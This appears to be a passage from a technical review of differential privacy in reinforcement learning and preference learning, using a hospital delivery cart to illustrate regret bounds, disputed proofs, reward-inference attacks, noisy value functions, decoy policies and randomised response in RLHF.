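Larger batches therefore need less randomness in each choice, but the cart also spends longer following an old policy. If only K and B vary, the regret from old policies grows like B, and the regret from privacy like K^(3/4)/B^(1/4). These balance when B = K^(3/5), so regret grows as K^(3/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100,000 deliveries, that suggests batches of around 1,000. Quadrupling the number of episodes multiplies this part of the regret by about 2.3, whereas regret that grows as √K doubles.

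The theorem requires that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate gives another candidate in the set. It also requires *coverability*, which means some fixed mix of situations includes everything the policies might visit, in reasonable proportion. For environments with deterministic transitions and a single reward at the end of each episode, He and Zhou only need the set to include the true Q-values.

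They also ran a small simulation with 243 candidates and four yes-or-no actions per episode. It recorded when each learner had suffered 95% of its final regret:

| Task | No privacy, no batches | No privacy, batches | ε = 8 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 24 | 37 | 127 |
| Hard | 31 | 34 | 87 | 218 |

Both private settings offer weak protection, since even ε = 5 allows a ratio of 148. The simulation didn't include anything near ε = 1. The episode numbers show when the losses levelled off, but not how large they were.

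### The disputed square root

Two earlier papers claimed a better rate than K^(3/5) for *linear MDPs*, in which the designer describes each action in each state by d known features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Ngo and colleagues claimed regret of order √K under JDP. *Towards Optimal Differentially Private Regret Bounds in Linear MDPs* (Sahu, 2025) claimed the same dependence on K with a smaller first term. He and Zhou argue that neither proof works.

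Ngo and colleagues' agent updates its policy only when it has collected enough new information, so the number of updates should grow only logarithmically with K. To measure this information, the agent keeps a matrix for each of the H steps in an episode that summarises the features it has seen. It updates its policy when the determinant of any of these matrices has doubled since the last update. Without noise, no determinant falls, so the product of all H determinants at least doubles with each update. This product has an upper limit, so there can't be many updates.

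But the matrices contain private data, and the agent adds fresh noise to them after every episode. One determinant could double while noise reduces another to 0.4 of its former value. Their product would then fall to 0.8 of its former value, and the limit on updates, which the privacy calculation depends on, would no longer follow. A second step of the proof fails for the same reason. It assumes that the agent's uncertainty about an action changes by at most a factor of 2 between updates, but He and Zhou show that the factor could grow exponentially with d.

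Adding the same noise every time would keep the matrices growing, but anyone who saw two successive versions could subtract one from the other to recover the latest user's contribution exactly. Sahu describes adding independent noise to each statistic and also updates the policy when a determinant doubles, so the objection applies there too.

Privacy barely reduced performance in Sahu's simulations, but simulations can't fix a flaw in a worst-case proof. The objection is convincing, since fresh noise can make a matrix smaller in some direction. It leaves open whether another algorithm or proof could achieve √K.

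*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026), a later paper by one of the critics, doesn't settle the question. It studies a harder problem, in which the reward functions can change from episode to episode. Its regret bound grows as K^(3/4), and privacy adds terms that grow only as K^(5/8) and K^(1/2). He again notes that noisy matrices need not grow, and avoids the difficulty by applying the determinant argument to noise-free matrices that exist only in the proof. The agent also updates in batches of fixed size, so the proof doesn't justify the updating rule in the disputed papers.

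### Privacy from exploration noise

Some agents already add noise to their estimates to explore. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (RLSVI) uses noise instead of an exploration bonus. Before each episode, it adds Gaussian noise to every estimated Q-value, with less noise for actions it has tried more often, and then follows the policy that looks best under the noisy estimates. The noise sometimes raises the estimate for an action with little data enough that the agent tries it.

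Lu and colleagues prove that this noise already provides JDP, so the agent needs no more of it and loses no performance. Changing one episode's rewards changes the average reward for an action tried N times by at most 1/N, and the noise partly hides that change. They add up the privacy loss over all states, actions, steps and episodes, and get

ε = 2AK/(H² × log(2HSA)) + 2√[2AK × log(1/δ)/(H² × log(2HSA))]

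For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.00001, the fraction 2AK/(H² × log(2HSA)) is 8,000/(400 × 9.68) = 2.07. Then ε = 2.07 + 2√(2.07 × 11.51), or about 11.8. That allows a probability ratio of more than 130,000, enough to turn a 1% suspicion into near certainty. The guarantee weakens as the agent learns, with ε staying below 1 only for the first 10 episodes and reaching 51.5 after 10,000.

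The true privacy loss is probably smaller. At each step, the proof counts a loss for all 400 combinations of state and action, but one episode's rewards affect the average for only one of them. Counting only that one would divide the fraction by 400 and give an ε of about 0.5 after 1,000 episodes.

Even then, the guarantee would hide only the rewards. Lu and colleagues assume that neighbouring users have the same states and actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover where the cart went or whether the lift was blocked.

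### When people can watch the cart

JDP protects a user from everyone else only as long as the actions the agent takes for her stay secret. Chowdhury and Zhou, and He and Zhou, both state this condition. The condition is reasonable for an app that shows each patient a recommendation on their own phone. The cart, however, drives through a public corridor, where anyone can see which ward it visits and when, so the nurse can't keep its actions secret.

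JDP limits what leaks through learning, but not what someone can infer by watching the cart. A cart that always follows the same fixed policy satisfies JDP with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee, because no user's data affects anyone else's delivery. Yet a visitor who sees it stop at Dialysis every Monday at eight still learns when that ward gets its medicine.

The guarantee still has some value in a corridor. Someone who starts watching on Tuesday sees only Tuesday's trips, which reveal little about Monday's orders if ε is small. The guarantee also partly protects a visitor who gets in the cart's way once, because the delay he causes is part of that episode's record. A porter who appears in 50 trips would need the guarantee to cover 50 episodes together.

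Visible trips can also influence later users directly. The definition of JDP compares two worlds in which every other user would respond to the agent in the same way. He's paper relaxes this by letting later reward functions depend on statistics the agent publishes, but still assumes that they don't depend on actions an earlier user received in private. If staff start avoiding the corridor because of Monday's trips, that can change what the cart does for the next person, and the noise in the cart's statistics doesn't hide this effect.

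The cart has to go to the right ward, but it can choose how to get there. In the steering example, the Surgery nurse preferred the fast trip and the Maternity nurse the back corridor, so a bystander who sees the route can infer something about each nurse's preferences. To hide this with ε = 1 per trip, the cart could take whichever of these two routes the nurse prefers with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27. The nurses would lose an average of 0.06 per delivery, but after ten observed trips, ε would be 10. If the cart always drove slowly down the main corridor, they would lose 0.08 per delivery, and its route would reveal nothing about their preferences, however often they ordered.

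## Hiding the rewards an agent has learned

A bystander can guess a nurse's preferences from the cart's route. *Inverse reinforcement learning* makes such guesses systematically by looking for rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. If the agent's rewards describe what a person wants, anyone who recovers them learns something about that person.

Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, consider the reward function the most valuable and most vulnerable information in a trained agent, ahead of the places it has visited and its knowledge of the environment. Rajabi and colleagues agree, and their 2022 algorithm tries to hide the rewards of an agent that judges risk by cumulative prospect theory (CPT).

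### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Suppose an observer knows how each of the cart's three routes scores for speed, quiet and safety, but not how much each nurse cares about them. If the cart always takes the best route for the person it serves, then a single fast trip to Surgery shows that the nurse's weights satisfy

w₁ ≥ 0.5 + w₂/4

where w₁ is her weight on speed and w₂ her weight on quiet. Speed therefore has at least half of her total weight. A trip to Maternity by the back corridor shows that speed has at most half of that nurse's weight. Choices between other routes would narrow both ranges.

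Behaviour never determines the rewards completely. Multiplying every reward by ten changes no choice, and if every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs a rule for choosing one set of rewards. Some methods choose rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. Others choose the rewards that make the observed behaviour most likely, assuming that the agent acts partly at random.

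Someone who works out only part of an agent's rewards can still misuse that knowledge. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of poachers who watch forest rangers on patrol to work out where the animals are. In a hospital, a thief could watch which deliveries a delivery cart handles most carefully and guess which ones contain valuable drugs.

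### Attacks on privately trained agents

*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether differential privacy prevents this. The researchers trained agents on 24 small grid maps, using eight combinations of learning algorithm and privacy method. Each combination ran at eight values of ε from 0.1 to 10, and once without privacy. An attacker who knew the map and the finished policy then tried to reconstruct the rewards.

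Prakash and colleagues found that the attacker's errors did not tend to grow as ε got smaller for any of the eight combinations, as they should have if the privacy methods protected the rewards. They concluded that making a policy private doesn't ensure that the rewards stay private.

However, the attack may have been equally poor at every ε. The reconstructions picked out a bar of obstacles on one map and the rewarding areas on another, but they also marked a possible dead end as rewarding. At ε = 0.1, one method added noise with a standard deviation of about 2,080 to every update. Unless the rewards were very large, an agent trained this way should have acted almost at random, which would reveal very little about them. Yet the attacker's error was about the same as without noise, so the error may be a poor measure of what a policy reveals.

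Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed, so their repeated runs may all have used the same noise. Each run should have had different noise, but in the examples they show, the variance of the reconstructed rewards between runs was only around 10⁻¹⁹.

#### Close numbers and correct rankings

Chirra and colleagues judge privacy by whether the rewards a spy recovers rank policies correctly, or at least lead to the same best policy as the true rewards. They object to judging it by how close the recovered rewards are to the true ones. Suppose the Surgery nurse values the fast trip at 0.78, the slow trip at 0.71 and the back corridor at 0.61. A spy who recovers 7.8, 7.1 and 6.1 is wrong by up to about 7 but knows her exact order of preference. If the spy recovers 0.70, 0.71 and 0.69 instead, no value is off by more than 0.08, but the slow trip wrongly appears to be her favourite.

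By this standard, acting at random can hide less than it seems to. One existing method uses the most random policy that still earns a set minimum reward. For a single choice of route, it takes each route with a probability proportional to exp(λ × value), where the minimum reward determines λ. With λ = 5, the cart would take the fast trip for the Surgery nurse 47% of the time, the slow trip 33% and the back corridor 20%. These frequencies reveal her ranking of the routes, as they would for any λ above 0.

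Chirra and colleagues prove the same for whole policies if the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state. In their experiments, ten recorded episodes were enough for an observer to find a policy almost as good as the best one for the true rewards.

Prakash and colleagues also attacked Wang and Hegde's method, which supplies the noise for Rajabi and colleagues' algorithm. The correlation between true and recovered rewards was 0.31 in randomly generated environments and about 0.1 in two grid worlds, so the attacker learned fairly little. But the method's returns varied widely as the noise increased, and in these tests it earned much less than the other seven combinations. An agent may reveal little about its rewards simply because it does its task badly.

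#### Leaks from training updates

An attacker may be able to learn what an agent saw and did without watching it. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs this information from a sequence of training updates, and it recovered the actions almost perfectly. Simple defences, such as removing some of the numbers in an update or rounding them slightly, still left substantial leaks.

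This attack recovers the agent's experiences rather than its rewards, but it would still be a privacy risk if the hospital sent the cart's updates to the manufacturer. According to *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025), other attacks target both the reward function and the transition probabilities, yet private reinforcement learning has received little attention compared with other areas of machine learning.

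### Adding noise to the value function

An agent that stores its values in a small table could add separate noise to each entry. Wang and Hegde study *deep Q-learning*, in which a neural network replaces the table and gives a value for any state, including ones the agent has never visited. Nearby states usually have similar values, so if each value had separate noise, an observer could average the values of 1,000 nearby states and reduce the noise by a factor of about 32.

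Wang and Hegde therefore add a random function g to the network's values. At each state, g is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise at states x and y has correlation exp(−β|x − y|), so it is nearly the same at nearby states, and averaging their values doesn't remove it. The agent generates noise only for the states it needs, taking into account the noise it has already generated for their neighbours.

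Rajabi and colleagues add this noise to CPT-Q values. Their algorithm, PP-CPT-RL, works as follows:

1. In state s, add noise to the network's CPT-Q for each action, and choose the action with the highest total.
2. Take that action N times from the same state, which is as hard to do outside a simulator as it was with CPT-SARSA. Each time, record the reward plus the discounted average of the noisy CPT-Q values in the next state.
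3. Estimate the CPT-value of these N results. This is the target.
4. Calculate the loss, ½ × [target − noisy CPT-Q(s, a)]². Continue from the next state that gave the best result.
5. After B states, adjust the network to reduce their average loss.

The agent chooses its actions using the noisy values, so watching its choices reveals no more about the rewards than seeing those values would. This is useful for a cart that drives through a public corridor, if the noisy values are private enough.

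### What the theorem guarantees

Rajabi and colleagues' theorem compares two reward functions that differ by at most 1 for every action in every state. If the agent adds enough noise, someone who sees the noisy value function after one update can hardly tell which of the two the agent used. For ε below 1, the proof requires

σ ≥ √(2 × log(1.25/δ)) × D / ε

D limits how far apart the two reward functions can push the agent's value function in one update:

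D² = L² × (v² + v), where v = (α/B) × (4k + 2c + 1)

L limits how steeply the network's output can change, α is the learning rate, and c is the largest gap between a target and the current value. The theorem sets β to 1/v. k sets a limit on the size of the noise, and each update's δ increases by exp(−(2k − 8.68√β × σ)²/2) to account for the chance that the noise exceeds it.

The printed theorem uses D² where the proof needs D. If D is below 1, following the printed version adds too little noise.

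The privacy argument is largely Wang and Hegde's, because CPT has almost no role in the proof. The proof treats the target as an ordinary reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Leaving out CPT does little harm with the paper's functions, because if the outcomes are all gains or all losses, changing each one by at most 1 changes the CPT-value by at most 1.

#### Wang and Hegde's guarantee

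Wang and Hegde's theorem covers the whole training run instead of a single update. With n updates, their proof requires

σ ≥ √(2n × log(e + ε/δ)) × D / ε

with a slightly different v in D. The noise grows with the square root of the number of updates because an observer may see the value function after each one.

In their experiment, an agent earned more reward the closer it stayed to the middle of a line. They trained it for 78 updates using noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, for which they report ε = 0.9. Their agent did much better than agents trained with two other private methods.

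But this theorem also uses D² in place of D, and they used the printed formula to choose their noise. With their settings, D is about 0.085, so the noise should have been about 3.7, nearly 12 times what they used. By the rule for Gaussian noise in the previous section, their agent's ε was about 13 instead of 0.9. Their results were best with noise below 0.4, so they don't show that the agent would still learn well with the noise it needed. (The settings also break the theorem's condition that 2k be larger than 8.68√β × σ. The two sides are 46 and about 131.)

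### From one update to a whole run

An agent usually needs many updates, and its privacy loss accumulates. Suppose each update has ε = 0.1 and the agent makes 10,000 of them. With δ = 0.00001, the total depends on how one adds up the losses:

| Method | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Simple addition | 1,000 |
| Advanced composition, a tighter rule for any private method | 153 |
| The rule for Gaussian noise | 12 |

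Even the lowest total allows a probability ratio of more than 160,000. To keep ε at 0.1 for the whole run, the agent would need about 100 times as much noise in each update.

These totals assume fresh noise for every update. As printed, PP-CPT-RL creates its list of noise values once and never clears it, so successive versions of the value function share the same noise, and subtracting one from another cancels it. Wang and Hegde's algorithm can clear the list, which they recommend doing after every update.

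The totals also assume, as both proofs do, that the two value functions are the same before each update, but the functions drift apart as training continues. Suppose a trip always ends with a reward of −5 under one reward function and −6 under the other, and an ordinary Q-learning agent starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. After one update, its estimates are −0.5 and −0.6, a difference of 0.1. After ten updates, they are −3.26 and −3.91, a difference of 0.65, which is too large for noise chosen to hide a difference of 0.1.

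The agent could avoid this problem by discarding its noise-free estimates and continuing from the noisy ones. Both printed algorithms instead continue from the noise-free network, and the final line returns it without adding noise. The proofs cover only the noisy version, so they apply to a released network only if the designer adds the noise first.

#### Rewards that differ by more than 1

The penalties in Rajabi and colleagues' experiment range from 5 to 50. Getting from 50 to 5 takes 45 steps of size 1, and each step can multiply the probability ratio by e^ε. The theorem therefore protects the difference between these two penalties only at 45ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 4.5, which allows a probability ratio of e^4.5, or about 90, after a single update.

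The proof can give a better result than this for a single update. The final 1 in the formula for v is the difference between the rewards, and c has to be about 50 if a penalty can be 50, so replacing the 1 with 45 increases the noise the proof requires by less than half. This doesn't help over a long run, because the values for the two penalties can end up 45 or more apart.

### The grid experiment

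Rajabi and colleagues tested PP-CPT-RL on a 10 × 10 square with continuous positions. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the top right without entering four obstacles, which have penalties of 50, 25, 10 and 5. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.9. The researchers compared agents with noise levels of 0, 1 and 5, each with and without CPT.

The paper gives the average number of visits to each obstacle but doesn't combine them. Multiplying visits by penalties and adding them up gives these average costs:

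| Agent | No noise | Noise of 1 | Noise of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT, takes the action with the highest value | 167 | 141 | 206 |
| No CPT, takes the action with the highest value | 294 | 258 | 417 |
| CPT, chooses actions at random by their probabilities | 149 | 135 | 386 |
| No CPT, chooses actions at random by their probabilities | 263 | 230 | 451 |

The agent clearly does worse with noise of 5, but in every row it does slightly better with noise of 1 than with none. A little noise may help the agent explore, or the difference may be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how much the visits varied between runs. The two ways of choosing actions may also use the same trained networks, so the four rows may not be independent evidence.

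The CPT agent that takes the highest-valued action makes fewer total visits to obstacles when noise is added, falling from 6.25 without noise to 4.99 and then 4.50, although Rajabi and colleagues say that stronger privacy leads to more visits. Its cost is still highest with noise of 5, because it enters the worst obstacle 3.7 times, compared with 1.1 times without noise.

CPT lowers the cost in all six comparisons, and the CPT agents always enter the worst obstacle less often. But without noise, the CPT agent that takes the highest-valued action enters the second-worst obstacle more often, 4.3 times compared with 2.6 for the agent without CPT. A cost of 167 is high when a good route avoids the obstacles, so these agents may not have finished learning.

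The experiment doesn't show how much a given level of privacy reduces performance, because the paper reports noise levels rather than ε. Converting noise to ε requires L, α, B, c and k, and the paper gives no values for them. If those stayed the same, five times the noise would mean one-fifth of the ε. Rajabi and colleagues also didn't try to recover the rewards from their trained agents, which Prakash and colleagues did with theirs.

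As in the 2021 experiments, no people took part, so the claim that the agents behave like humans is based on intuition. Rajabi and colleagues leave a mathematical account to future work.

### Adding noise once

A designer can avoid accumulating privacy loss over updates by adding noise to the reward function once and letting the agent plan only with the noisy copy. *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) tested this approach in simulations of several agents acting together. With ε = 1.3, the agents lost as little as 5% of their reward on average. They did better when each agent added noise to its own rewards than when noise was added to the reward function they shared.

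Wang and Hegde also compared their method with adding fresh noise to every reward the agent received. With that noise, the agent didn't improve at all during training at their stricter privacy setting. A single noisy copy needs less noise, but it requires a complete reward function at the start, which a cart still collecting ratings from the nurses doesn't have.

The amount of noise needed also depends on the size of the difference being hidden. To hide whether an obstacle's penalty is 5 or 50 with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 221. With that much noise on both penalties, the planner would rank the 5-point obstacle as the worse one 44% of the time. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because a planner that reliably avoided the worse obstacle would reveal which one it was.

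### Misleading the observer

Chirra and colleagues propose misleading the observer instead. Their agent behaves as if it had different rewards, as far as it can while earning a set minimum of its true reward. For the Surgery nurse, the cart could use the back corridor as a decoy. If she accepts an average value of 0.69 instead of 0.78, the cart can take that corridor on 53% of trips, and an observer who counts trips will think she prefers it.

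With Chirra and colleagues' method, the user knows in advance how much reward she may lose, which Wang and Hegde's method doesn't guarantee. The better of its two versions also hid the rewards slightly better than Wang and Hegde's method, with correlations of 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05 between true and recovered rewards. The other version hid them less well, with correlations of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.34.

Deception has no privacy guarantee like ε, and it may fail against someone who knows the method. An observer who knows that the cart uses decoys and that the nurse's minimum is 0.69 would suspect that the more frequent route is the real one. Chirra and colleagues tested two observers who expected deception and tried to separate the real behaviour from the decoys. Both learned less than an observer who used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but neither tried to reverse the deception method.

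In this example, the nurse also loses more with the decoy (0.09 per delivery) than she would if the cart hid her preferences by always taking the slow trip (0.07).

Some information has to leak if the agent is to do what its user wants. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) separates this part from the rest:

I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C)

S is the secret, V is everything the observer sees, and C is what the task forces the agent to show. I measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the hospital promises the Surgery nurse her preferred route, any policy that keeps the promise will reveal that route to anyone in the corridor. But if the cart also flashes a light for people who care about speed, the hospital can remove the light without slowing her delivery.

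## Private preference reports and people with uncommon preferences

An agent that learns from comparisons gets a nurse's preferences from the nurse herself, while an observer has to infer them from what the cart does. If she doesn't want the hospital to know which of two deliveries she preferred, her phone can disguise her answer before sending it. This is a form of local differential privacy (LDP).

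### Flipping answers at random

The simplest disguise is *randomised response*. The phone sends her true answer with probability

α = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, it sends the truth 73% of the time. The hospital then receives "back corridor" with probability 0.73 if that was her answer and 0.27 if it wasn't. The ratio between these is 2.7, the most that ε = 1 allows.

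The hospital can't undo the flip for one nurse, but it knows α, so it can correct the total. If a share p of all true answers favours the back corridor, the expected share among the reports is

q = (1 − α) + (2α − 1) × p

With p = 0.8 and ε = 1, q is 0.64. To recover p, the hospital subtracts 0.27 and divides by 2α − 1, which is 0.46. The division also makes any chance error in q about 2.2 times as large, and making up for that takes about 4.7 times as many answers. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, express this as an effective sample size:

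(2α − 1)² × n = [(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)]² × n

| ε | Chance that the phone sends the truth | Unflipped answers that 1,000 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60 |
| 1 | 73% | 214 |
| 2 | 88% | 580 |

For a simple count of opinions, these figures hold when people are evenly divided. The loss is greater when few people hold one of the views. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers favour an unusual route. Without flips, the hospital could estimate that share with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With ε = 1, the standard error is 3.1 points, the same as with 49 unflipped answers. The hospital could then hardly tell a 5% minority from no minority.

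### Learning from flipped answers

A preference learner that ignores the flips will conclude that people care less than they do. In the usual model of comparisons, someone who chooses the back corridor 80% of the time has a reward difference of 1.39 between the two trips. If the learner sees 64% and takes it at face value, it infers a difference of 0.57. Wu and colleagues avoid this by building the flips into the model:

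P(report favours A over B) = α × σ(Δ) + (1 − α) × σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the true reward difference, and σ is the curve that turns it into a probability. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove that this straightforward approach is nearly optimal. They report that the earlier paper *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) could prove only a slower rate of learning for it, and so introduced a different loss function.

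Wu and colleagues study language models. Their agent sees a situation, such as a user's question, and makes one choice. It tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from a reference policy

The reference policy is usually the model before preference training, and a larger β lets the agent move further from it. The best policy's probability for each action is the reference policy's probability times exp(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

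In the offline version, the agent fits rewards to stored reports, lowers its estimates where it has little data, and applies that formula. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/[(2α − 1)² × n], so doubling the number of reports halves the loss. The bound also grows with β, with the number of candidate reward functions, and with how poorly the data cover the best policy's choices. Wu and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1 and large n, no method using locally private answers can improve on this dependence on ε and n.

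Weng and colleagues instead judge the offline policy by its reward alone. The bound on its loss then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and privacy multiplies that bound by 1/(2α − 1), or 2.2 when ε = 1. At that ε, the agent needs about 4.7 times as many reports to reach the same bound as it would without privacy, under either measure.

In the online version of Wu and colleagues' method, the agent offers two actions each round, one drawn from its current policy and the other from a policy that favours actions with uncertain rewards. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and privacy again multiplies the bound by 4.7 when ε = 1. But the algorithm is often too slow to run when there are many candidate reward functions, so Wu and colleagues tested only the offline version.

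That test used a language model with one billion parameters and 38,821 comparisons of chatbot answers. The win rate was 0.538 before preference training. Training with flipped answers gave 0.530 at ε = 0.1, 0.554 at ε = 0.5 and 0.607 at ε = 2. The result at ε = 0.1 isn't surprising, since by the formula all those reports are worth only about 97 unflipped ones. A different method without privacy reached 0.704. Wu and colleagues don't report results for their own method without flips, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of privacy alone.

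Mistakes do more damage if they enter after the flip. If nurses press the wrong button for 5% of answers, the added loss in Weng and colleagues' bounds is proportional to 0.05. If someone instead tampers with 5% of the reports on their way to the server, the added loss is proportional to 0.11 at ε = 1, because correcting for the flips also magnifies the tampering.

### One answer or everything a user has said

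Suppose a nurse answers 50 questions, each with ε = 1, and always prefers the quieter trip. About 37 of her 50 reports will favour it, and the chance that most of them do is above 99.9%. Her reports together therefore reveal her preference, even though the flips hide each answer.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes *item-level* privacy, which protects one answer, from *user-level* privacy, which protects all of a person's answers together. To give user-level privacy by randomised response, the phone has to divide ε among her m answers. With 50 answers and a total ε of 1, each answer gets 0.02, and the phone sends the truth only 50.5% of the time.

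The hospital then learns less from her as it asks more questions. At a total of ε = 1, one report is worth 0.21 of an unflipped answer, ten reports together are worth 0.025, and fifty are worth 0.005. The hospital would learn more if her phone picked one of the fifty questions at random and answered only that one.

Zhang and colleagues derive the same effect for a reward model with d weights and n users. The bounds on the error in the weights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are:

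| | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Randomised response, upper bound | d√m / (ε√n) |
| Their method, AUP-RLHF, upper bound | d/√(mn) + d√d / (√m × n × ε) |
| Any user-level private method, lower bound | d/√(mn) + √d / (√m × n × ε) |

With AUP-RLHF, the error falls as each user gives more answers. But its server sees everyone's true answers and adds noise later, whereas randomised response hides them from the server. Part of the difference between the two methods is therefore that AUP-RLHF requires the nurse to trust more people.

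AUP-RLHF works by treating each user's answers as one unit:

1. For each user in a batch, average the changes to the reward weights that her answers call for.
2. Check that most of these averages are close together, and stop if they aren't.
3. Drop users whose averages are far from most of the others.
4. Average the rest, add noise and update the weights.

If the remaining users are close together, replacing one of them can't move the average far, so a little noise is enough. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same true weights, so an unusual average can only be due to chance, and dropping it does little harm.

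In a hospital, the unusual average may belong to a nurse who wants something different from the others. Suppose a batch has 20 users in two groups that are far apart. If the groups have 18 and 2 members, the check passes, ignoring its noise, and the method drops both members of the smaller group. If they have 17 and 3, the check fails and training stops. With these thresholds, the method ignores a distinct minority below about 11% of users and can't train at all with a larger one.

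Zhang and colleagues' experiments included no group with different preferences, as far as the reported setup shows, and the privacy protection was weak. At ε = 3, in a summarisation task with 1,800 users and 50 answers each, every private method lost to the original model more often than it won. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF's win rate with one of the two models rose from 39% to 63%, but ε = 8 allows a probability ratio of almost 3,000. They also say that AUP-RLHF always adds less noise than a simpler user-level method, but their figures show slightly more at ε = 1 with 50 answers per user (2.43 against 2.40).

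### Making only the reward model private

Randomised response protects a person's answer but not the question they were asked. If the nurse compares two deliveries of a particular drug, the pair of deliveries may be more sensitive than her choice between them. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole record, which contains the situation, both options and the answer.

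Cho and Sun's method trains a reward model with differential privacy and then derives the policy from that model without using the records again. The second step only processes a private output, so it doesn't raise ε. Other methods add noise while training the policy itself, which is harder to do well. A policy's training updates can be arbitrarily large when it gives an action a tiny probability, so the designer has to limit their size before adding noise, and this distorts learning. Cho and Sun's reward model is a weighted sum of d fixed features, and the size of its updates has a known limit.

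With n records, the policy's loss is at most of the order of

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

for a fixed limit on how far it may move from the reference policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the loss without privacy. With three features and ε = 0.1, the terms are 0.06 and 0.12 for 50 records, but 0.003 and 0.0003 for 1,000. Privacy stops being the larger cost at about 1/ε² records, here 100.

Cho and Sun also prove that any private method has a loss, in the worst case, of at least the order of

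max{d/n, min[1/(nε), d/(n²ε²)]}

The two bounds agree when n is above 1/ε² or between d/ε and 1/ε². With fewer records, they differ. The hard case in the proof is a pair of problems that differ only in one rare situation, where they have different best actions. Privacy limits how strongly the policy can respond to the few records that reveal the difference. Under this limit, a cart that rarely delivers at night would have trouble learning that night deliveries need a different route.

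In a test with 32,000 training comparisons, the private reward model ranked 59% to 60% of unseen pairs correctly for ε between 0.5 and 2. Two methods with private policy training scored 52% to 53%. The scores aren't quite comparable, because the first comes from a reward model and the others from the probabilities that policies give to whole answers. The test also didn't score the final policy in Cho and Sun's method. Their simulations did score it, and their method did best with 1,000 records when the policy had to stay close to the reference. With 100 records and a looser limit, its loss was higher than that of private policy training (0.323 compared with 0.176).

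In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) return to protecting only the answer. Their method trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They show that reversing an answer changes the training update along only one direction, which depends on the texts being compared. The method randomises the update only along that direction and, unlike plain flipping of answers, doesn't bias the update. They applied it to models with up to 32 billion parameters. The guarantee covers one comparison, and the privacy loss adds up if training uses that comparison repeatedly.

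### Whole trips in an unknown building

A language model's answer depends only on the model and the question, but a cart's trip also depends on whether the lift works, which the cart has to learn. The private results above don't cover this kind of learning about the environment, and results that cover it omit either privacy or preference comparisons.

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) lets an agent learn from comparisons of whole trips when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. The agent's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends such guarantees to a much broader class of environments. In each episode, the agent tries two policies from the same starting state and learns only which trip the user preferred. Neither paper guarantees privacy.

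| | What it protects | Learns unknown transitions | Learns from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One answer | No, single choices | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues | One answer | No, whole answers to a question | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | All of a user's answers | No, reward weights only | Yes |
| Cho and Sun | One full record | No, single choices | Yes |
| He | One episode | Yes | No |
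| Pacchiano and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | Yes |

Combining the two may be fairly easy if only the answers are secret. The cart could learn how often the lift fails from its undisguised trips, and the flips would slow only its learning about preferences. But none of these papers proves this. If the trips are secret too, the cart also has to add noise to its map of the building.

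### When one person can change the decision

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect the result, but a hospital that wants to protect its worst-off user needs a rule that responds to that person. The following argument about this conflict is not in any of the papers above, but it requires only simple arithmetic.

Suppose 20 users each report how well a timetable suits them, from 0 to 1, and the hospital publishes the group's welfare with noise added. If welfare is the average of the reports, changing one report moves it by at most 1/20, or 0.05. If welfare is the minimum, one user can move it by 1 by changing her report from 1 to 0 when everyone else reports 1. Noise has to grow in proportion to the largest possible change, so the minimum can need 20 times as much noise as the average for the same privacy.

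With 20 users, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the rule for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of 0.25 for the average and 4.9 for the minimum, which is enough to hide a value between 0 and 1. With 200 users, the noise in the average falls to 0.025, but the noise in the minimum stays at 4.9. The generalised Gini function needs an amount of noise between these two, because one user can change it by at most its largest weight. If the worst-off of 20 users has a weight of 0.1, the function needs twice as much noise as the average.

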